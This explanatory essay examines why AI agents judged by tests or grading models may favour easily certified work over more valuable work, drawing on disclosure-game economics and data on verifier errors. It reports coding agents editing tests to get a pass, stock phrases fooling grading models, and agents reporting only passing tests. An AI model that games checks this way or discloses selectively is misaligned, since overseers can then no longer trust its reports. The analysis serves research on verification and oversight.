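# AI agents that favour strategies whose success is easy to certify

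## Checks, evidence and the choice an agent makes before it is judged

An AI agent works on a task over many steps, reading files, running programs and choosing what to do next. A person or an automatic check then judges the result. When a task allows several approaches, the prospect of this judgement may lead the agent to favour a strategy whose success is easy to certify over a better one whose merit the checks would miss. Economists have found a similar bias in models of company managers and politicians, who also choose a course of action before its results are known, and who can later show the good results and keep quiet about the bad ones.

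Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its invoicing service, which sometimes charges customers the wrong amount. The agent could write a narrow patch that corrects the faulty calculation and leaves the rest of the code alone, or it could redesign the service. On a scale that counts everything the company cares about, the patch is worth 6 and the redesign is worth 10. The tests will probably confirm that the patch works. The redesign also corrects the fault, but most of its benefit comes later, when engineers can safely change the code to add a tax rule or a currency, and no test measures that benefit.

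The company is the overseer, the party that judges the agent's work. The figures 6 and 10 are true values, meaning how good each result is by the overseer's real aims, whether or not a check can show it. The redesign is the first-best choice, the available option with the highest expected true value. But an agent judged only by the tests has good reason to write the patch. The tests run on the day the work is finished, the patch will probably pass them, and they will not measure the extra value of the redesign. A redesign also changes more code, so it has more ways to break a test that used to pass.

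The patch is honest work, unlike some better-known failures. An agent tampers with a check when it edits the tests, or the program that runs them, to get a pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the language-model developer Qwen Team, describes some coding agents that did this. An agent dresses up a flawed output when it adds surface signs of success. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that stock reasoning phrases, for example, can lead a grading model to approve a wrong answer. An agent that could not write a sound redesign shows no bias by writing the patch, because the patch is then its best option.

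### Verifiers and what they cover

A verifier is any procedure that returns a verdict on the agent's work. In a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi sort automatic verifiers by how they work. Answer checkers extract a final answer and compare it with a reference. Execution-based checkers run the work, for example by running a test suite on a program. Model-based verifiers are language models that grade another model's output. A human reviewer is also a verifier, but a slow and expensive one.

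Verifiers make two kinds of error. A verifier gives a false positive when it accepts work that fails the requirement, and a false negative when it rejects work that meets it. If r* is the reward the designer intends and r̃ is the reward the verifier gives, each either 0 or 1, then the false-positive rate is P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0) and the false-negative rate is P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1).

Whether a verifier errs more by rejecting correct work or by accepting incorrect work depends on what it examines. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct solutions. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard evaluation for school mathematics problems that looks for "The answer is" followed by a number, and so marks down correct solutions that end differently. Unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour, tend to err by accepting incorrect code. Gupta and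 Joshi report an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, which found, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, a known-incorrect patch that still passed. Grading models also tend to accept incorrect work. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model in the same role produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

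Coverage is the part of true value that a check responds to. A verifier can be free of errors and still have poor coverage. For example, an invoicing test suite might pass every version of the service that computes correct amounts and fail every other version. Both its error rates would be zero, yet it would return the same verdict on the patch and the redesign. Error rates compare verdicts with a stated requirement that somebody had to choose. Gupta and Joshi make this point about mathematics, where a right answer reached through flawed steps is a success if the designer asked for right answers but a false positive if the designer asked for valid reasoning.

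Even the strictest checkers leave this gap. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement captures the problem somebody had in mind.

The Qwen Team builds software tests for training from real changes that programmers made to fix reported problems. The tests must fail on the code before the fix and pass on the code after it, so they can tell whether the code was repaired but not whether one adequate repair is better than another. The team writes in *The Verification Horizon* that unit tests cover "only a thin layer of intent", since the real purpose of a change may depend on offline discussions, old project conventions or what the maintainers expect. Such tests also miss how easy an invoicing service will be to maintain.

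### Where the verdicts go

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a task, an automatic verifier scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The name comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. RLVR is attractive because it saves money. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it as replacing expensive human labels with automated verifiers, often with rewards restricted to 0 or 1 so that a model has less room to exploit the scoring.

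A common version of the algorithm samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and Aᵢ sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If six of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.75, so each passing attempt is 0.25 above it and each failing attempt is 0.75 below. A patch and a redesign that both pass get the same encouragement, because the calculation doesn't include the difference between 6 and 10. If all eight attempts pass, the model learns nothing from the group.

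Verifiers also choose among candidate answers after training has ended. In best-of-N selection a model writes N candidates and a verifier picks one to submit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a simple form of this, in which the verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the system submits a random candidate from those it accepted. Let p be the chance that any one candidate is correct. By Bayes' rule, an accepted candidate is correct with probability

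pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.2, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the formula gives about 69%. This is a ceiling because extra candidates make the verifier more likely to accept something but do not make the accepted work any better. Cutting f to 0.01 raises the ceiling to about 96%. On a hard task, where wrong candidates outnumber right ones, even a low false positive rate can make a large share of the accepted work wrong.

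A search that stops at the first accepted answer is even more vulnerable to false acceptances. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that writes and refines proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A false acceptance ends the system's work on a problem with an invalid proof, whereas a false rejection only delays it, because the rejected proof usually stays among the candidates for refinement. The developers therefore required all 16 judgements from their verifying models to agree before accepting a proof. In an audit of 300 proofs, relaxing the rule to 14 of 16 raised the false-acceptance rate from about 1% to 17%.

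In deployment, the verdict on an agent's work determines whether anyone uses it. A company may merge an agent's change only if the tests pass and a reviewer agrees, and an agent that can run the tests itself will often keep editing until they pass. Developers can also train agents on these verdicts. The Qwen Team, for example, extracts training signals from the comments and behaviour of people who use its coding agents. It regards users as the most faithful verifiers available because the work is meant to serve their intentions.

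### Evidence that an agent can withhold but cannot forge

A passing test is a piece of evidence of the kind studied in the economic theory of verifiable disclosure, where a party can show evidence or withhold it but cannot forge it. The worry is that the party will disclose selectively, showing what is favourable and hiding the rest. The theory's first important result was that, under certain conditions, the party gains nothing by doing this.

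Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained why using the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds 0 to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or something vague, such as "at least six", but may not lie.

A seller with 100 apples will say so, because any vaguer statement would bring a lower price. Buyers who hear no number can then rule out 100. The seller with 99 now has the best box among the silent sellers and would get a lower price by being grouped with them, so that seller gives a number too. The same reasoning applies to 98 and so on down, until only a seller with an empty box stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers end up assuming the worst that a statement allows, so they treat "at least six" as six, and the seller might as well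 disclose everything.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can always disclose all his data, so he will never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than full disclosure would. But if the buyer reasons correctly, his estimates must match the true quality on average across everything the salesman might know. Since no report does worse than full disclosure and the average gain is zero, no report does better either, so the salesman never benefits from hiding data.

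The result holds only if somebody can check the claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which any third party can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. An agent's statement that its redesign will be easier to maintain looks more like the doctor's claim. The buyer must also know that the seller has the evidence. Milgrom acknowledged that this assumption is strong, since the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested dropping it by letting the amount of data vary in a way the buyer could not verify, but did not pursue the idea.

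In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm earns. If unravelling worked, investors would punish every silence. Dye's explanation was that a silent manager may simply have no evidence to disclose. A manager with bad news can then pass for one with no news, and a manager who truly has none cannot prove it.

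The apple boxes show how much this changes. Suppose the seller has a counting machine that works with probability q, and buyers cannot tell whether it worked. Let x̂ be the no-evidence belief, the value that buyers assign to a box when they see no count. A seller with a count shows it only if it is higher than x̂. Silent sellers are therefore a mixture of those whose machine failed, whose boxes are average, and those who are hiding a count below x̂. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, sets out the buyers' inference by Bayes' rule, and with the penalties left out it comes to

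x̂ = [(1 − q)m + qG(x̂)·E(v | v < x̂)] / [1 − q + qG(x̂)]

where v is the number of apples, m is its average and G(x̂) is the chance that a box holds fewer than x̂. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and the machine works half the time, x̂ comes out at about 41. A seller who counts 30 apples keeps quiet and gets the price of 41. If the machine works nine times in ten, x̂ falls to about 24. Only as q approaches 1 does it fall to zero, which is Grossman's case.

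Honest sellers bear a cost too. A seller with 90 apples and a broken machine also gets the price of 41 and cannot do better.

Later models keep Dye's explanation but vary the evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews several of them and traces each result to the same cause, which is that the amount of evidence is uncertain and nobody can prove that they have none. In one of these, Shin's 2003 model, the evidence is a set of yes-or-no signals and the sender may show any selection of them. An agent that runs many tests and reports only the ones that passed is in much the same position. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) adds quality that changes over time. In that model, a sender may hold back good but undated evidence so that it looks fresh when disclosed.

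An overseer who receives the redesigned invoicing service is in the same position as Dye's buyers. The service comes with no evidence about how easy it will be to maintain. Hardly any software comes with such evidence, so the overseer cannot conclude from its absence that maintenance will be difficult. A reasonable overseer settles on a middling estimate, which is too low for a good redesign and too high for a poor one.

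The apple seller's box is already full, so the seller decides only what to say about it. The invoicing agent also chooses what to do in the first place, and it can consider how likely each option is to produce evidence it can show. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) added this earlier decision to Dye's model. In one version, the agent favours projects that are more likely to yield evidence, even if they have somewhat lower expected value.

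## How the prospect of showing good results distorts the choice of project

Ben-Porath and colleagues begin with a simpler case, in which every project is equally likely to yield evidence. Even then, selective disclosure may lead the agent to pass over the best project. The possible loss is much larger when some projects yield evidence more often than others.

The full model also has a challenger, whose interests oppose the agent's and who can find and show unfavourable evidence. Without a challenger, only the agent can disclose anything, and the model has three stages.

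In the first stage, the agent chooses a project from a fixed list. Each project is a lottery over outcomes, which are non-negative numbers, and the agent knows the odds but not the result. In the second stage, the agent receives, with probability q, evidence that proves the outcome x exactly, which it can show or withhold. In the third stage, the observer forms a belief b, the expected value of x given whatever the agent has shown. If the agent proves that x is 6, then b is 6. Everybody learns the true outcome later.

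The observer sees only the evidence the agent shows, not which project the agent chose. If the agent shows no evidence, the observer cannot tell whether it has any.

The agent's payoff is αx + (1 − α)b, where α is the outcome weight, the share that depends on true value. A company manager, for example, may care about both the firm's eventual profits and today's share price. A politician may care about voters' welfare but face re-election before the results of a policy are in. Even an unselfish manager would have this payoff if they faithfully served shareholders who may have to sell early, because those shareholders also care about today's price.

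Before choosing, the agent expects a project to give it

αE(x) + (1 − α)[(1 − q)x̂ + qE max{x, x̂}]

Here E(x) is the project's expected true value, and x̂ is what the observer believes the value to be when shown no evidence. With probability 1 − q the agent has no evidence to show, so the observer believes x̂. With probability q the agent has evidence, which it shows only if x is above x̂, so the observer believes whichever of x and x̂ is higher. For example, if x̂ is 4 and the agent has evidence, the observer believes 6 when the outcome is 6, but still believes 4 when the outcome is 0.

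In equilibrium, the agent chooses the project that is best for it given x̂, and x̂ is correct given that choice. The observer's beliefs then match the truth on average, so the agent's expected payoff equals the expected value of the project it chooses. Like Milgrom's salesman, the agent gains nothing on average by hiding results, but it can lose if the chance to hide them leads it to choose a worse project.

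### A sure 4 against an even chance of 6 or 0

Suppose one project yields 4 for certain and the other is a gamble that yields 6 or 0 with equal chance. The sure 4 is the first-best choice, because the gamble is worth only 3 on average. Let α be zero, so that the agent cares only about what the observer believes, and let q be between 0 and 1.

If the observer expects the agent to choose the sure 4, a silent agent gets credit for 4. An agent that secretly takes the gamble can then do better. It withholds any evidence of a 0 and still gets 4, and it shows any evidence of a 6 and gets 6. Its expected payoff is

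(1 − q)·4 + q·(½·4 + ½·6) = 4 + q

This is more than 4, so the agent would take the gamble. The observer can do the same calculation, so has no reason to expect the agent to choose the sure 4.

If the observer expects the gamble, silence may mean that the gamble failed, and x̂ falls to 6(1 − q)/(2 − q). With q at one quarter, x̂ is about 2.57. The gamble gives the agent 3 on average. If the agent switched to the sure 4, it could prove the 4 only a quarter of the time and would otherwise get 2.57, which averages about 2.93. So it keeps the gamble.

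A higher q makes the sure 4 more attractive because the agent can prove it more often. At q = ½, switching from the gamble to the sure 4 gives the agent exactly 3, the same as gambling. For q up to ½, the gamble is the only equilibrium. For higher q, the agent chooses at random, taking the gamble with probability 2 − 2q. At q = ¾, for example, it gambles half the time and averages 3.5.

The agent would be better off if it could credibly promise to take the sure 4, but it can't, because the observer cannot see whether the agent kept the promise.

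Selective disclosure causes this loss. Suppose instead that evidence, whenever it exists, reaches the observer whether it is good or bad, as it might under a law that forces companies to publish their results. If the observer expects the sure 4, the gamble now gives the agent (1 − q)·4 + q·3, or 4 − q, and the agent has no reason to take it. For any project the payoff becomes

αE(x) + (1 − α)[qE(x) + (1 − q)x̂]

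The agent can increase this only by choosing a project with a higher E(x), so it makes the first-best choice unless α and q are both zero. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that in earlier models of short-sighted managers, managers influence what investors learn only through the projects they choose, whereas here the agent also controls disclosure.

The example relies on conclusive evidence. If evidence were slightly noisy, so that any result could appear whatever the true outcome, an observer who was certain the outcome was a 4 would dismiss a reported 6 as noise, and the agent would gain nothing by gambling. Ben-Porath and colleagues work through a similar pair of projects and find that noise removes the incentive to gamble only if the observer is certain of the outcome. If every project has the same set of possible outcomes, a little noise changes the equilibria only slightly.

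### The preference for risk, and a limit on the loss

Theorem 1 covers projects with the same expected value. It uses the fact that

E max{x, x̂} = E(x) + E max{x̂ − x, 0}

The last term is the average shortfall below x̂, where outcomes at or above x̂ count as zero. An agent with evidence can hide these shortfalls. If two projects have the same expected value, the agent therefore prefers the one with the larger average shortfall, because that project must also have better results to show when it goes well.

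A project is strongly riskier than another if both have the same expected value and it falls short of x̂ by more on average, for every x̂ between the lowest and highest possible outcomes. For example, a project equally likely to yield anything from 0 to 10 is strongly riskier than one with the same range whose odds peak at 5 and fall off evenly on both sides. Theorem 1 shows that if α is below 1, q is strictly between 0 and 1, and all projects share the same lowest and highest outcomes, the agent never chooses a project in any equilibrium when a strongly riskier one is available. Its preference is strict, so it would accept a slightly lower expected value to get the extra risk.

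The preference for riskier projects can weaken when the manager decides how much to invest after choosing the project, as in *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency* (Guttman and Meng, 2021). The option to withhold bad news is still worth more for a riskier project, but a manager who has received no information is also more likely to invest the wrong amount in one, which makes risky projects less attractive.

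Theorem 2 limits how much the agent can lose. Whatever projects are on the list, its equilibrium payoff is at least this fraction of the first-best value:

[α + (1 − α)q] / [α + (1 − α)q(2 − q)]

For a given α above zero, the agent keeps the smallest fraction of the first-best value when q = √α/(1 + √α). That fraction is (1 + √α)/2, which is about 72% when α = 0.2 and falls towards one half as α approaches zero.

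The loss disappears at both extremes of q, provided α is above zero. If the agent never has evidence, it cannot influence the observer, so it can only try to increase true value. If it always has evidence, it ends up disclosing everything, as Grossman's apple sellers do.

When α is zero, the minimum of one half follows from comparing the agent's chosen project with the first-best project. Because outcomes are never negative, max{x, x̂} is at most x + x̂, so an agent with evidence gets at most E(x) + x̂ on average from the project it chose. It would have got at least the first-best value from the first-best project, since it could have shown the outcome. Because it preferred its own choice, E(x) + x̂ must be at least the first-best value. In equilibrium, showing nothing never raises the outcome that observers expect, so x̂ is at most E(x), and E(x) is therefore at least half the first-best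 value.

A long shot can bring the loss close to this limit. Suppose a project yields 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average, and evidence arrives only 1% of the time. The observer then learns very little from silence, and x̂ is about 0.99. If the observer expects the agent to take the long shot, the agent gains nothing by switching to a project that yields 1.98 for certain. When evidence arrives, the sure project would raise the observer's belief by about 0.99, while the long shot has a 1% chance of raising it by about 99, which is the same on average.

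These limits hold only if no outcome has negative value. If a project can do serious harm, the result can be arbitrarily worse than the first best.

A higher α, meaning that the agent cares more about a project's true value, always improves the worst case across all possible lists of projects, but it can make the agent do worse on a particular list. Ben-Porath and colleagues construct an example with three projects worth 748, 738 and 729 on average. In one equilibrium the agent chooses at random between the 748 project and the 738 project, which is more likely to produce a good result to show. When α rises, the 748 project becomes more attractive. The agent keeps choosing at random only if silence hurts it more, which makes the 738 project attractive again. Silence hurts the agent more only if the observer has lower expectations, and those expectations are correct only if the agent chooses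 the 748 project less often. The agent's average payoff therefore falls even though it cares more about true value. Between α = ¼ and α = ⅓, the payoff in the worst equilibrium of this example also falls as α rises.

### When some projects are easier to prove than others

Each project now has its own q, called its transparency. In the invoicing example, the patch has a high q and the redesign has a low one.

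Differences in transparency do not distort the choice of project by themselves. Suppose again that evidence reaches the observer whether it is good or bad, and that the observer expects a project to be worth 3 on average. If no evidence appears, the observer still expects 3, because bad results are no more likely to be missing than good ones. Switching to a project worth 10 then raises the agent's payoff from true value and cannot lower the observer's average belief, even if evidence about the better project is rare. The agent therefore makes the first-best choice as long as α is above zero.

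With selective disclosure, if two projects have identical odds and an uncertain outcome but one is more transparent, the agent does not choose the less transparent one in any equilibrium. This holds for any α between 0 and 1 (Theorem 6).

The two projects have the same expected value, so the part of the payoff that comes from true value is the same for both. Without evidence, the observer believes x̂ whichever project the agent chose. With evidence, the agent gains the amount, if any, by which the outcome exceeds x̂. The more transparent project offers this gain more often, so the agent strictly prefers it unless the gain is always zero.

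The gain could always be zero only if x̂ were at least as high as the best outcome of either project. In that case the less transparent project would give the agent less than x̂, because its expected true value would be lower than x̂. But the agent's equilibrium payoff cannot be lower than x̂, because it is the average of the observer's beliefs, which are x̂ after silence and at least x̂ after evidence. So the agent has no reason to choose the less transparent project.

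Under the same payoff formula, an agent may give up a good deal of value for transparency. Suppose α is 0.2. An opaque project yields 10 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 5, and the agent can prove the result 40% of the time. A transparent project yields 8 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 4, and the agent can prove the result 80% of the time.

If the observer expects the opaque project, x̂ is 3.75. The agent would get 5 by choosing that project but 5.16 by switching to the transparent one, so it switches. If the observer expects the transparent project, x̂ is about 1.33. The agent gets 4 by choosing that project and would get about 3.45 by switching to the opaque one. Choosing the transparent project is therefore the only equilibrium, and the agent gets a fifth less than the first-best value.

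### How bad the result can get

When projects differ in transparency, the agent's equilibrium payoff can fall to α times the first-best value, but no lower (Theorem 7). This is because the agent can always switch to the first-best project and get the α share of its true value, even if the observer thinks the result is worthless. With α = 0.2, the minimum is 20% of the first best, compared with 72% when all projects are equally transparent.

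An example based on Ben-Porath and colleagues' proof, with α still at 0.2, shows how the payoff can fall so far. One project yields 10 for certain, but the agent can never prove it. The other yields 6 or 0 with equal chance, and the agent can always prove the result.

Suppose the observer expects the gamble. The agent could always prove a 6, so the observer takes silence to mean a 0, and x̂ is zero. The gamble gives the agent 3 on average. The sure 10 would give it 0.2 × 10 = 2 for true value and nothing for the observer's belief. The agent therefore keeps the gamble, although a project worth 10 was available.

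Now suppose the observer expects the agent to choose the sure 10. An agent that did so would stay silent, so x̂ is 10. The agent gets 10 from this choice. If it took the gamble, it would hide the result either way, since even a proven 6 would lower the observer's belief. It would then get 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 10, or 8.6, so it keeps the sure 10.

| The observer expects | No-evidence belief x̂ | Payoff from the sure 10 | Payoff from the gamble |
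|---|---|---|---|
| The gamble | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The sure 10 | 10 | 10 | 8.6 |

Both choices are equilibria, so the bad result depends on what the observer expects. The agent prefers the gamble when x̂, the credit the observer gives a silent agent, is below 2.5, and the sure 10 when it is above 2.5. At exactly 2.5 there is a third equilibrium, in which the agent takes the gamble six times in seven and averages 4. An observer could get the sure 10 by giving a silent agent credit for 3, but this would not work in the example with the 40% and 80% chances of proof, where the transparent project is the only equilibrium.

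The bad equilibrium, in which the agent chooses the gamble, can persist even if the agent cannot always prove the gamble's result. Suppose the agent can prove the result 90% of the time and discloses only good results. The observer's estimate when it sees no evidence, x̂, is then about 0.55. Switching to the sure 10 would give the agent 2.44, less than the 3 it expects from the gamble, so it keeps the gamble. If the observer received the evidence whether it was good or bad, x̂ would be 3 and switching would give 4.4, so the agent would choose the sure 10. Under selective disclosure, the bad equilibrium persists as long as the chance of proof is at least about 74%.

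In all these cases the agent bears the loss, because the observer is not fooled. An observer who expects the gamble correctly values the result at 3 on average. An investor who bought at that price would pay a fair amount, and the seller would miss out on a project worth 10. A test with a fixed scoring rule would not adjust for the gamble in this way.

### When the agent already knows how the projects will turn out

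The agent in these examples chooses before it knows how its gamble will turn out. *Investment Decisions, Voluntary Disclosure, Myopia, and Bounded Inefficiency* (Guttman, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) changes this assumption and finds a much smaller loss. In its model, a manager learns the values of two projects before choosing one. If she chooses project A, she can prove its value at once or keep it hidden for a while. If she chooses project B, she can prove nothing until later.

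Investors may still suspect that a silent manager is hiding a poor project A. But once she has decided to stay silent, the short-term share price is the same whichever project she chooses, so she chooses the better one if she puts any weight on long-term value. Investors know this, so the price after silence is at least the average value of project B.

Guttman and colleagues consider a case where each project's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A manager who always chose the better project would average two thirds. As the weight the manager puts on long-term value approaches zero, the price investors set when she stays silent approaches 3 − √6, or about 0.55. She makes a mistake only when both projects are worth more than this and B is the better one, because she may choose A to show its value. These mistakes lower the average by 2.27%. If the weight is exactly zero, there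 is also an equilibrium in which she always chooses A and investors set a price of zero if she stays silent. That equilibrium lowers the average by 25%.

For any distribution of the two values and any positive weight on long-term value, the loss is at most half of the first best. The bound in Theorem 7 is 1 − α, which is nearly all of the first best when α is small.

The same reasoning removes the bad equilibrium in the example with the sure 10. Suppose the agent knew in advance whether the gamble would yield 6 or 0. If it planned to stay silent, it would always choose the 10, because silence would lead to the same belief whichever option it chose and the 10 has the higher true value. Silence would then imply that the agent had chosen the 10, so x̂ would be 10 and the agent would choose the sure 10 every time.

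The size of the loss depends on how much the agent learns before it commits to a project. Guttman and colleagues argue that investors leave the choice to a manager because she knows more than they do. In the model of Ben-Porath and colleagues, the agent knows no more than the observer when it chooses, and the observer would do better to make the choice itself. The invoicing agent probably falls between these cases. It can learn something about a redesign by reading the code, but it cannot be sure how the redesign will turn out until it has done the work.

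### When success has more than one part

An agent that can prove only some parts of its success faces a different bias. Ben-Porath and colleagues call it "hitting for the fences", after a baseball batter who swings for a home run. They imagine a political leader whose choices affect the economy and foreign affairs. The result on each issue is either a success, worth 1, or a failure, worth 0. The leader can prove each result with probability q, independently of the other, and shows only successes.

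Suppose a leader must choose between two policies, and success is harder in foreign affairs than on the economy. One policy has a 90% chance of success on the economy and a 10% chance in foreign affairs. The other is more balanced, with chances of 70% and 30%. Each produces one success on average. Theorem 8 shows that the leader chooses the balanced policy, because it is more likely to succeed on the harder issue.

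With q at one half, an observer who expects the balanced policy and sees no evidence about the economy puts the chance of success there at about 54%, because success was likely and the leader may have been unable to prove it. After silence about foreign affairs, the same observer puts the chance at about 18%. Proof of success would raise the observer's estimate by about 46 percentage points on the economy and 82 in foreign affairs, so the leader has more to gain from a success in foreign affairs. If neither issue is harder under both policies, the leader chooses between the policies at random.

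This result assumes that success is equally easy to prove on both issues. If the leader could prove the outcome only 5% of the time in foreign affairs but still half the time on the economy, the same calculation would favour the policy with a 90% chance of success on the economy.

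## Models in which better verification can lead to worse choices

Observers in the model of Ben-Porath and colleagues give a silent agent some credit. A stricter overseer might credit only what the agent can prove. *Preference for Verifiability* (Rommeswinkel, 2026) studies decision makers who face such an overseer. The main example is a firm that wants to show stakeholders it has cut its carbon emissions.

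### Credit for the worst outcome a proof allows

The firm does not know which of several states of the world is the true one. After it acts, it may receive proof that the true state belongs to a certain set, which Rommeswinkel calls a verifiable event. Stakeholders then credit the firm with the worst outcome that the proof leaves open. The firm chooses the option with the highest average credit, or expected certification utility. For a finite list of states this is

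U(a) = Σₛ μ(s) · max_E min_t u(a(t))

Here μ(s) is the probability of state s, a(t) is the outcome of option a in state t, and u is the firm's utility from that outcome. The maximum runs over the verifiable events E that contain s, and the minimum runs over the states t in E. So the firm shows its best proof in each state, gets credit for the worst outcome consistent with that proof, and averages the credit over all states.

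Suppose the firm has a fixed budget and three options. It can pay for tree planting, buy renewable energy certificates (RECs), or make its own production more efficient. Certificates for trees and for renewable energy are plentiful in states s and t and scarce in state u. In state s, buying RECs also pushes other customers towards dirtier electricity. The outcomes, in megatons of CO₂ avoided, are:

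| Option | State s | State t | State u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| RECs | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Efficiency | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The firm can prove that certificates were plentiful by showing the ones it bought. It cannot prove that they were scarce, because it could have bought only a few when more were available. It also cannot prove whether the state was s or t, because that depends on how other customers would have behaved otherwise.

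Let p be the probability of scarcity, and let utility equal megatons. Trees then score 70(1 − p) + 10p, RECs score 60(1 − p) + 10p, and Efficiency scores 40. The firm chooses Trees if p is below one half and Efficiency if p is above it. It never chooses RECs, because its proof never rules out that they avoided only 60 megatons.

If t has a probability of 80% and the other two states 10% each, RECs avoid 87 megatons on average and Trees avoid 64. The firm still plants trees, so it avoids 23 fewer megatons on average than it would with RECs.

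More proof would help in this case. If the firm could prove nothing, it would choose Efficiency and avoid only 40. If it had a study showing that RECs do not shift demand in this market, it could combine the study with its certificates to prove state t. RECs would then score 87, and the firm would buy them.

But Rommeswinkel also gives an example in which more proof makes the choice worse. Suppose the Efficiency option is removed, RECs are slightly better in state u (say 10.01 instead of 10), and t has a probability of 99%, with s and u at half a percent each. If the firm can prove nothing, it gets credit only for the worst outcome of the option it chooses, which is 10 for Trees and 10.01 for RECs. It therefore buys RECs, which avoid about 30 megatons more than Trees on average.

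If the firm becomes able to prove state s whenever it occurs, Trees score 10.30 and RECs 10.26, so the firm switches to Trees and loses the 30 megatons. It can now prove the 10-megaton advantage that Trees have in a very rare state, but it still cannot prove the 30-megaton advantage that RECs have in the state that almost always occurs.

Corollary 5 shows that whenever the firm can prove more than before but still cannot prove every state, its choice improves for some lists of options and gets worse for others. The firm chooses the option with the highest expected utility from every list only when it can prove every state.

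Unlike an agent that can hide bad results, a firm that gets credit only for the worst case avoids uncertain projects unless it can prove how they turned out. Without that proof, a redesign of the invoicing service that might be worth anything from 4 to 16 would earn credit for only 4, so the firm would choose a patch that is certainly worth 6.

Rommeswinkel also models the opposite motive, obfuscation utility, in which a hostile critic presents the proof and the firm points to the best outcome still possible. The formula is the same with the maximum and minimum swapped. If the critic can prove whether certificates were plentiful or scarce, RECs score 100(1 − p) + 10p, and the firm buys them unless p, the probability of scarcity, exceeds two thirds. Rommeswinkel says that a high probability of scarcity would move this firm towards Efficiency even if the critic could prove only that certificates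 were plentiful. But under the formula, RECs would then score 100 in every state.

When state t has a probability of 80%, this greenwashing firm makes a better choice than the firm that wants proof. When s has a probability of 80% and t only 10%, Trees avoid 64 megatons on average and RECs avoid 59, so the firm that wants proof makes the better choice. Persuading firms to seek proof therefore does not always improve their choices.

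Rommeswinkel assumes that the same proofs are available whichever option the firm chooses. This assumption fits evidence about market conditions better than tests of a particular program, because an agent's design partly determines what a test can show. Rommeswinkel avoids the more general case because it would allow almost any behaviour.

### A court that sees only part of what the agent knew

An overseer may see the outcome clearly but not why the agent expected a better one. For example, a doctor chooses a treatment using test results and personal judgement, but if it fails, a court can examine only the test results. In *The Wrong Kind of Information*, Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2022) study how the quality of each kind of information affects the doctor's decision.

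In their model an agent can undertake a risky project or do nothing. It sees a report, which a court can later verify, and has a private judgement, which the court cannot verify. Each is favourable or unfavourable, and is right more often than not. An unbiased agent gains 1 if the project succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. A biased agent gains 1 from any project it undertakes. The court wants to fine biased agents, but it can fine an agent only after a failure.

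Kuvalekar and colleagues focus on cases where the project is worth undertaking if at least one of the two signals is favourable. The difficulty arises when the report is unfavourable, because the law should then deter biased agents whose private judgement is also unfavourable, but not unbiased agents whose judgement is favourable. Kuvalekar and colleagues call it a chilling effect when fear of a fine stops an unbiased agent from undertaking a worthwhile project.

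Let o be the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An unbiased agent will accept a fine of up to o − 1, and a biased agent will accept one of up to o + 1. The fine therefore has an upper and a lower limit:

Fᵘ = o₊ − 1 and Fᵇ = o₋ + 1

Here o₊ is the odds when the report is unfavourable but the private judgement is favourable, and o₋ is the odds when both are unfavourable. A fine above Fᵘ deters the unbiased agent, and a fine below Fᵇ does not deter the biased one.

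In one of their numerical examples, 9 projects in 13 would succeed and private judgement is right 75% of the time. The limits then depend on the accuracy of the report:

| Accuracy of the report | Highest fine that avoids chilling (Fᵘ) | Lowest fine that deters (Fᵇ) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.89 | 1.32 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 1.19 |

A fine of 1.5 achieves both aims when the report is 70% accurate, but no fine can when accuracy is above 75%. Failure is more likely after an unfavourable report if the report is more accurate, so both kinds of agent expect to pay the fine more often. The unbiased agent also dislikes the failure itself, so the upper limit on the fine falls faster than the lower limit.

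Suppose 55% of agents are unbiased and the court can commit to a fine in advance. When the report is right just under 75% of the time, every agent decides correctly, and efficiency, the average number of successes minus failures per opportunity, is about 0.51. Just above 75%, a fine that deters biased agents also discourages unbiased ones from acting, and efficiency falls to about 0.47. Without the fine, it would be lower still, at about 0.46. Efficiency does not return to about 0.51 until the report is right about 80% of the time.

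This is essentially Proposition 1, which holds even if the court cannot commit and instead decides after each failure whether the agent was probably biased. Efficiency falls only around the threshold, and a large enough improvement in the report raises it. If the report is almost always right, a heavy fine for any failure leads agents to undertake only good projects.

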